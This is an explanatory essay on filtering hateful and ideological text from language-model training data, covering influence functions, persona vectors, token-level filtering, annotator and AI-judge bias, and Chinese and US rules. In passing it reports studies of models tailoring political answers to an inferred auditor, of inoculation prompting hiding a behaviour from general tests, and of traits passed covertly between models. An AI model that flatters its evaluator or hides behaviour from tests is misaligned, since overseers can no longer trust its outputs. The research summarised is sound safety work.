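The method works only where many people change their usage at once. Suppose the vectors for the ordinary and coded senses of "jogger" are at right angles and equally long. If half the uses on a forum become coded, the word's average vector turns by 45 degrees. If 0.5% of the uses on the whole web become coded, it turns by about 0.3 degrees, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A developer therefore needs to know a text's source before its date is much use.

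Looking for sudden changes in how a word is used also misses old codes such as "cosmopolitan", which has had its antisemitic sense for so long that recent web text shows no sudden change. Many sudden changes have nothing to do with hate. For example, the words used around "corona" changed in early 2020 because of a virus. Slang changes quickly among young people and in some minority communities, so a filter that treated every new sense as suspicious would affect their writing most.

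A page's date is more useful for interpreting a code once people know about the code. Arviv and colleagues describe how antisemites first put triple brackets around the names of Jews, then around words such as "bankers" and "globalists", then pronouns such as "they", and occasionally the names of other minorities. After journalists explained the symbol, its opponents adopted it. So brackets around a name are stronger evidence of antisemitism in a page from early 2016 than in one from a few months later.

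Web crawls make it hard to date a page, because they record when the crawler visited it, which may be years after the author wrote it.

### Influence functions

Source, community and time are indirect evidence of what a text means. A developer might care more about whether the text makes a model more likely to produce hateful output. Training the model twice, with and without the text, would measure this directly, but doing so for each of billions of documents is impossible. An *influence function* estimates the effect without retraining.

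Training changes a model's parameters. For any piece of text, a program can calculate the small change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of the model writing that text. Call this list of changes *g*. The influence of a training document *x* on an output *q* is then:

*influence of x on q = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(x)*

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. *H* describes how sharply the model's errors grow as each parameter changes, and dividing by it corrects for some parameters being easier to change than others. If both texts push the parameters the same way, the influence is positive, so training more on *x* makes *q* more likely.

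A model with only two parameters can serve as an example if we ignore *H*. If *g* is (2, 1) for a hateful sentence and (1, 1) for a forum post, the post's influence on the sentence is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. A cookery page with a *g* of (−1, 1) has an influence of −1, so training on it makes the sentence slightly less likely. Neither result depends on whether the texts share any words.

In practice, though, influence functions often pick out texts that share words. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) looked for the training data behind a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The highest-scoring data was about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, and had little to do with violence. Used naively, influence functions can make the same kind of error as a blocklist.

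### Deleting influential text or penalising it

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions can make a model less toxic. They trained Pythia-160M, a very small model, on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. To define toxicity, they averaged *g* over openings from Real Toxicity Prompts whose continuations a classifier had rated toxic. They then deleted the documents with the highest influence and trained the model again.

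Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but the model's error in predicting ordinary text grew by 21%. Many of the highest-scoring documents were harmless, because common tokens such as "the" and punctuation had a large influence on any output.

Coalson and colleagues therefore changed the method in several ways:

1. They subtracted the average *g* for harmless continuations from the average for toxic ones, which cancels the influence of common words.
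2. They scored each token separately, so that a long document with one abusive sentence doesn't receive a single misleading score.
3. They began with the documents that had the most high-scoring tokens, and selected those tokens with the one on either side, up to 2% of all tokens.
4. They left the selected tokens in the data and penalised the model for predicting them.

The last step changes what the model tries to minimise during training:

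*loss = −(sum of log P for ordinary tokens) + (sum of log P for selected tokens)*

Normal training uses only the first sum, which falls when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The second sum has the opposite sign, so the model does better by giving the selected tokens a low probability.

To compare methods, the researchers had each model continue the same openings 25 times and counted the openings for which at least one continuation was toxic. They used two classifiers to score toxicity. Detoxify was trained mostly on open abuse, and the other was trained on ToxiGen to recognise implicit toxicity. These are the results for a model with a billion parameters:

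| Training | Openly toxic | Implicitly toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Without documents containing a listed word | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Without documents that Detoxify rated toxic | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| With the penalty on 2% of tokens | 6.5% | 23.0% |

The penalty reduced open toxicity ninefold in this model and tenfold in the smallest one. It reduced implicit toxicity by a factor of only 2.4, but that was still clearly better than either filter. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of choosing tokens more carefully and penalising them, so deletion guided by the better scores might have done better than the first attempt suggests.

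The ninefold figure also makes the method look better than it is, because Detoxify both chose the toxic examples and scored the results. If Detoxify mistakes a dialect for abuse, the penalty teaches the model to avoid that dialect. In principle, a developer could replace the toxic examples with courteous essays that promote a hateful worldview, and the rest of the method would work unchanged, but nobody has reported trying this.

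The model also got worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 to 22.2, while the two filters left it almost unchanged. The researchers expect the damage to shrink with more training data.

Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model would have taken 145 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Using the smallest model and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, with similar results. At those rates, scoring three trillion tokens would take between 22,500 and 435,000 hours. The lower figure is about what it took to train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

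### Persona vectors

A method that needs less computation looks at how the model represents a text instead of calculating how training on it would change the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to traits such as cruelty or flattery. To find one, developers need only a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

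Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. A program prompts the model to answer questions once with the trait and once with its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for. The program then averages the model's internal numbers over each set of answers and subtracts:

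*v = average with the trait − average with the opposite*

To screen training data, the program runs each example through the same model and calculates *v · a*, where *a* is the average of the model's internal numbers for that example. A high score means the model represents the example much as it represents its own cruel answers.

Kowal and colleagues compared scoring training data with a persona vector to scoring it with influence functions, using a set of human-written conversations, 2 to 3% of which were toxic. Training a small model on the full set raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that scored safest on the persona vector gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all very low, so the gain in safety is small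 in absolute terms. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the persona vector and 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

At that speed, a single machine would still need over 150,000 hours for a corpus of 9.7 billion documents, the size of Dolma 3's web text after deduplication. A developer would have to use a smaller model or first narrow down the text with a signal that needs less compute.

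Persona vectors worked well when the harmful data resembled the behaviour, as bad medical advice and offensive opinions do. They sometimes failed completely on data that looked unrelated, such as mathematics answers with deliberate mistakes, which can also make a model behave badly. Influence functions worked better on such data. Kowal and colleagues got the best results by combining the two methods, calculating each example's influence on the persona vector instead of on one particular output. This took as long as calculating an ordinary influence function.

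To screen pretraining data, a developer needs the vector before most of the training has happened. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors for traits such as "evil" form within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining and can still steer the finished model. A developer could therefore extract a vector almost at the start and use it to screen the remaining text. But the team tested steering, not screening, and the early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3).

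They also studied only four traits: evil, flattering, rude and humorous. A polite racist essay shows none of these on the surface. A vector for the belief that one religion's members can't be loyal citizens is easy to describe but might be harder to extract, since a model that refuses to write answers expressing that belief provides nothing to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails for some traits, although researchers can sometimes recover the vector from a related model that was further trained in a different way.

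### Traits that nobody thought to look for

A more basic limit is that someone has to choose the trait in advance, which can miss other harmful effects of the data. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers trained models to state false facts about recent events, using two sets of examples for each fact. They produced the first set by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the second by describing a world in which it was true. Neither set contained anything harmful, but training on them made the models give more harmful answers to unrelated questions. The first set had the larger effect for 11 of the 12 facts.

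A guard model flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any set, and a language-model judge at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly bad medical and financial advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also scored the sets on eight persona vectors. Both sets scored higher than true statements for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors did respond to the falsehoods. But the two sets had nearly the same scores, which did not show that one was more dangerous. The researchers conclude that the method can't screen for a failure nobody has anticipated. A developer who prepared vectors for racism and antisemitism could likewise miss a new hostility toward some other group.

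Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated output, is the hardest case because readers can't find any sign of the trait in the text. Influence functions look promising because they don't depend on meaning. In September 2026, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three such methods in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They repeated the experiment in which a teacher model passes its favourite animal to a student model through number sequences, and ranked the sequences by their estimated influence on the student's choice of animal.

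Success depended heavily on the model and the animal. With a small Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on the top 30% of sequences passed on the whole preference, while training on the rest passed on little. The method worked less well for elephants. Ranking whole sequences worked poorly with a Llama model and had almost no effect with Olmo 3, except for dogs. Ranking single tokens was more reliable, but usually less effective than comparing the teacher with other teachers that prefer different animals. A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can't make that comparison. The influence functions also relied on knowing the trait, because the researchers specified which animal to look for.

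Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, removed that requirement in October. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher model write several datasets for different tasks and trains a separate copy of the same student on each. The copies change in different ways because the tasks differ, but the teacher's trait changes all of them in the same way. STIFLE looks for that shared change:

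*trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change*

Here *S* measures how much the copies' changes vary, so dividing by it shrinks whatever differs between tasks. The researchers then exaggerated the direction they had found until the student began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, which identified the trait. They could also remove the direction with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

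STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to inspect the result. It also requires that one model wrote all the data. It is therefore useful for checking training text that an earlier model wrote or rephrased, but poorly suited to web pages, whose millions of authors share no single trait.

### Keeping the text and changing what the model learns from it

A developer can filter part of a suspect page instead of keeping or deleting all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to label individual tokens and compared two ways of treating the medical ones. With *loss masking*, the model still receives the tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. With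 *removal*, a blank marker replaces the tokens in the input.

Filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. With the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, a developer would need about 7,000 times as much computing to match an unfiltered model's medical ability after token filtering, and about 30 times as much after document filtering. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered one. By contrast, other researchers found that models were harder to align when their training data contained less toxic text.

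Loss masking could suit a history book that quotes Nazi speeches. The model would read the speeches but learn to write only the historian's comments on them. But in a sentence like "Those families will never be loyal to this country", the harm comes from the whole sentence rather than any single token. Masking would have to cover the full sentence, and often the full essay, and masking a full essay differs little from deleting it.

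Rewriting keeps the page and changes the wording. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite hateful texts without changing their meaning. At each word, the program compares this model with a small one trained on hate speech, and suppresses the words that the small model favours most. It produces several versions of each text and keeps the one with the highest score:

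*score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original*

λ is a weight between 0 and 1. When the researchers further trained GPT2-XL, an old model, on the rewritten texts, the share of test openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 42% to 18%. Detoxify had supplied both the toxicity in the formula and the final figures, so the method partly optimised its own test.

The formula has a worse problem with ideological text because it rewards versions that keep the original claim. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the original uses a slur to say that landlords should turn a religious group away. A version that politely advises landlords to "consider whether such tenants fit in" might have a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.9, for a score of 0.925. A version that rejects the claim might have a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.6, for a score of 0.79. The program therefore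 keeps the polite recommendation to discriminate. This kind of rewriting can hide hate from a blocklist that would have caught the original.

Labelling leaves the text unchanged but puts a marker in front of each document that a classifier rates as toxic, so the model learns to connect the marker with such text. When people use the model, the developer leaves the marker out or adds one for harmless text. Rathi and Radford list several teams that have tried versions of this. The model keeps its knowledge of hateful language, which would help it recognise such language when judging a page.

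Coalson and colleagues write that labelling and filtering toxic examples have generally worked less well than other methods. In a related technique, *inoculation prompting*, developers add to each bad training example an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to show it only on request. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, other researchers found that this can hide the behaviour from general tests while leaving it intact for prompts that resemble the training examples.

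Labelling also doesn't protect people whose writing classifiers misjudge. Their writing stays in the corpus, but if a classifier marks African American English as toxic, the model learns to avoid the dialect whenever it is meant to produce harmless text. A label giving only a page's site and date would avoid that judgement, and the model would have to learn what each source is like.

The methods for finding harmful text differ in whom they can hurt as well as in what they cost.

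| Signal | What it catches | Whom it may harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Coded or polite text on known extremist sites, but not copies elsewhere | Ordinary users of blocked sites; with chosen sites, people in trades and in Asia | Very low, because the crawler already has the address |
| Author and community | Ambiguous words and symbols, if their users mostly talk to extremists | Critics, journalists and researchers who deal with extremists | High, because web crawls lack the accounts and connections |
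| Time | New codes that many members of a community adopt at once | Groups whose slang changes quickly | Moderate, but it needs reliably dated text |
| Influence functions | Text that makes a chosen kind of output likelier, even in ordinary words | Speakers of a dialect that the chosen examples wrongly treat as toxic | 7.5 to 145 processor hours per billion tokens |
| Persona vectors | Text that resembles a trait someone has described | Novelists and historians who reproduce hateful voices | About a minute per 1,000 short examples |

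## Who decides that a worldview is toxic

Before developers can use a list of extremist sites, an influence function or a persona vector, somebody has to decide which sites are extremist or which outputs count as hateful. Blocklists involve judgement too, since someone decided that "sex" belonged on Shutterstock's list. But anyone can read that list and object to a word, and two developers who apply it to the same pages will delete the same ones. If a developer instead asks whether a text presents a group as inferior, two honest judges can disagree, and neither can prove the other wrong by pointing to a word.

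Sabadin and colleagues write that every moderation system contains a theory of what harm looks like. Anyone can inspect a blocklist's theory, but a classifier's theory comes partly from the beliefs of the people who labelled its examples, and a language-model judge's theory comes from what the model absorbed during training. People argue about worldviews in elections, courts and churches, so a developer who deletes one takes a side in some of those arguments.

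### How annotators' beliefs change labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how much annotators' beliefs affect what they call toxic. They recruited 641 Americans online and had each rate the same 15 posts for racism and offensiveness. Five posts were racist but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that insulted no group. Participants also answered questionnaires about their attitudes, including one on racist beliefs that covered denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

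The table gives correlations between annotators' attitudes and their average ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| Annotator's attitude | Racist posts, rated for racism | Posts in African American English, rated for racism | Swearing, rated for offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
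| Traditional values | −0.24 | Not significant | 0.25 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant | Not significant |

People's racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation (the squared correlation) in their ratings of how racist the racist posts were, but less than 1% of the variation for posts in African American English. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, many of which contained swearing. Conservatives again rated the dialect posts as more racist, especially those with a reclaimed slur. In the first study, White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, so annotators' race alone doesn't explain the dialect bias in toxicity labels.

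The first study had only five posts of each kind, and its largest correlation is partly due to overlap between the questionnaire and the posts. One of the racist posts plays down anti-Black racism, and someone who scores high on the questionnaire probably agrees with it. But the same thing would happen in real labelling, because people rarely mark a claim as toxic if they think it is true. The disagreement was also mostly one of degree, with White annotators rating the racist posts 3.59 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and Black annotators rating them 3.85.

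Developers usually turn such ratings into one label by majority vote, which can hide the disagreement and magnify it. Suppose 70% of liberals and 40% of conservatives would call a certain essay toxic (invented figures). The chance that at least two of three annotators do so is:

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

This gives 78% for three liberals and 35% for three conservatives, so a 30-point difference of opinion becomes a 43-point difference in labels. According to Sap and colleagues, some makers of hate speech datasets deliberately chose liberal annotators.

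Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, found that even moderation by a representative group of annotators doesn't treat everyone equally. They used judgements by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. In each simulation, they drew a team of 20 respondents and let one rater's judgement decide whether to remove each comment that anyone on the team had rated. They then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group this removed.

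As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users still got the least protection from a team that matched the US population. When five people voted on each comment, Black respondents remained less protected than white ones until about 60% of the team was Black. A majority vote tends to follow the majority's idea of toxicity even when the team is representative.

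These figures describe what people perceive, and Chen and Lee don't claim that any group's perception is correct. A developer who wants the labels to reflect the views of the people under attack would have to give those people's judgments extra weight, which is a political decision.

### Whether language-model judges take sides

Using the same language model to label every page removes the variation between annotators but leaves open whose view the model applies. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's assigned politics affects its labels in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They gave six models personas, which are short descriptions of invented people to imitate, and had the models answer a political questionnaire in each role. They kept the personas with the most extreme answers and had the models label hateful content in those roles.

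The personas barely changed overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, was 80.8% accurate without a persona and 81.3% accurate with one. But the personas made a large difference on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled as hateful. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 69.6% of the posts attacking liberals when it played left-wing personas and 51.0% when it played right-wing ones. For posts attacking right-wingers, the figures were 63.1% and 75.9%.

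Suppose a developer applied these rates to a collection with 1,000 hateful posts about each side:

| Persona | Posts removed | Posts left that attack liberals | Posts left that attack right-wingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 1,327 | 304 | 369 |
| Right-wing | 1,269 | 490 | 241 |

The totals are nearly equal, so a developer who checked only the overall removal rate would see little difference. But after the right-wing filter, the model would train on twice as many attacks on liberals as on right-wingers.

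This pattern appeared only in the two larger text models. A smaller Llama model flagged more posts when given left-wing personas, whichever side the posts attacked. An earlier paper by the same team, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that political personas had almost no effect on how models labelled images with text. The size of the effect may depend on whether the text is about politics. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that assigning models different Myers-Briggs personality types also changed their hate speech labels.

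Developers have little reason to give a judge an extreme persona, so a model's ordinary leanings matter more. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave left-leaning answers to political questionnaires by default. Their answers shifted right when the asker was presented as a conservative Republican, and the models that had leaned furthest left shifted most. If this carries over to labelling, which the audit didn't test, a judge's decisions could depend on hints in the prompt about the developer's politics.

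However, a model's political lean on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily produce biased labels. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemma and Qwen models with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. Political personas could move a model most of the way across the questionnaire's scale, but they had only a modest effect on the probability it assigned to a post being hateful. The choice of model mattered far more. Without a persona, Qwen3 4B caught 24% of hateful posts about Muslims and Gemma 3 27B caught 69%.

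Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million generated sentences. They inserted the names of 125 groups into the same hostile phrases, so any difference in scores between groups came from the system, not the insult. The table gives average hate scores, from 0 to 1, for two of the groups and six of the systems.

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
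|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Perspective | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Scores from different systems aren't quite comparable, and Mistral's service rated nearly everything as hateful. The last column is a fairer comparison because it compares each system with itself. All six treated hostility toward Christians as worse, but OpenAI's service did so far more than the others, including OpenAI's own GPT-4o. On average, the seven systems also gave higher scores to attacks on people's race (0.79) than to attacks on their class (0.58) or education (0.56). This ranking resembles the law in many countries, which protects people from discrimination by race and religion more often than by class. A developer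 may agree with the ranking, but measuring accuracy can't show that it is right.

Judges also disagree about an author's attitude, which a developer must know to separate text that promotes a hateful worldview from text that reports one. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three language models labeled other models' political answers "anti", "neutral" or "pro". Each pair of judges agreed on 70 to 78% of the answers from open models, but on only 40 to 58% of those from Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

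Telling the judge where a text comes from can help it interpret ambiguous words but may also bias its judgment. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed with the same political statements to different degrees depending on whether the prompt attributed them to a person from China, the United States or France.

### What governments and developers have written down

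China regulates the text itself. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, requires companies to check each source of training data before and after collecting it. They can't use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information", and they must remove all such information from the remaining sources with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The rules also forbid training on anything the authorities block, and they include a section on the keyword library that companies must keep.

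A national standard with the same title, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It keeps the 5% limit and the three ways of filtering, but its chapter on training data no longer bans blocked information, and the standard no longer says that companies must filter "thoroughly". According to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard is formally a recommendation and sets a minimum of 10,000 entries for the keyword library.

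The 5% rule would work reasonably well against hate on forums such as Stormfront, which has enough hateful sentences to fail. But the rule's effect depends on what counts as illegal and unhealthy. The standard refers to 29 kinds of risk, and the translators of the 2024 text note that some of its provisions concern China's political system and history. A draft companion standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, has a class of risks for violations of "Socialist Core Values". A foreign newspaper that often criticises the Communist Party could therefore fail the same test as Stormfront.

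The United States has instead set a rule about models' answers, and only for models that the government buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour, but makes an exception for partisan judgements that the user asks for or can easily see. The order does not limit what developers may train on, and it is unclear whether deleting pages for their worldview would count as building in an ideological judgement. Someone must also decide which answers are neutral, and officials may disagree.

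Developers have published very little about ideology in their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a harm filter in the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek later helped to draft the 2025 Chinese standard, though. The developers of TildeOpen are a rare exception, because they explain why they remove Russian text on certain topics.

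### What developers should filter

The narrowest policy is to remove only text that is unlawful or dangerous, such as instructions for making weapons. Legislatures and courts would then decide in public what to exclude, and a company's staff would not have to judge anyone's worldview. Filtering also removes precise technical knowledge more effectively than it removes attitudes. The policy would keep a courteous essay arguing that a minority is replacing the nation, wherever that essay is legal.

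Speech laws differ between countries. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and legal in the United States, and Chinese law forbids much ordinary political criticism. A developer who follows one country's law applies it to users everywhere, and one who follows American law would keep nearly all of Stormfront in the training data.

Others would also remove texts with dehumanising worldviews, which present a group as inferior, dangerous or entitled to fewer rights. Supporters can answer the charge of partisanship by arguing that this definition concerns people's worth, not policy, and protects every group alike. A developer can test whether a judge applies it evenly by swapping the group names in a text and checking whether the label changes. Splitting the definition into separate questions might also make decisions easier to dispute, which is the idea behind the checklist in *xList-Hate*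 (2026).

Someone still has to apply the definition to the hard cases. Readers who fear that the nation is being replaced will see the essay as a demographic forecast, and the evidence on annotators suggests they would label it as one. A company under pressure from a government or its own employees could also broaden the definition by adding a sentence to the judge's prompt. It could delete millions more pages that way, and nobody outside the company would know.

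A third group would keep everything and shape the model's attitudes in later training. The model would then know what extremists say, which would help it recognise their language, and developers could revise the later training without starting again. Meta came close to this with Llama 3. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, its developers detected toxic text but didn't remove it, and used the detection results in a later step.

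This only postpones the political decision, because someone still has to choose the attitudes that later training instils. Those attitudes may also be shallow. Debevc and colleagues found that telling models to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale. That was among the largest changes for any statement, so it isn't typical. Anyone who downloads an open model can also retrain it, which often undoes such safeguards.

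The last proposal, which can be combined with any of the other three, is for developers to publish what they removed and let others audit it. The case of C4 is the best argument for it. Dodge and colleagues could show how disproportionately the word list removed African American English only because they had the corpus both with and without the filter. If a company had kept the unfiltered version private, outsiders could have criticised the words on the list but could not have measured their effect.

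The best objection to a full release is that it would give extremists a large, sorted collection of hateful text, along with private information and copyrighted pages that the developer meant to discard. An audit also can't settle a disagreement about values. It may show that a judge deletes more pages by religious conservatives than by secular liberals, but not whether it should.

A developer could avoid most of the first problem by publishing the URLs of the removed pages, their scores, the exact prompt and the version of the judge. Outsiders could then fetch a sample of the pages that are still online, run a different judge on them and have readers with different political views examine the pages where the two judges disagree. To find hateful pages that the filter missed, they would need the same information about a sample of the pages it kept.
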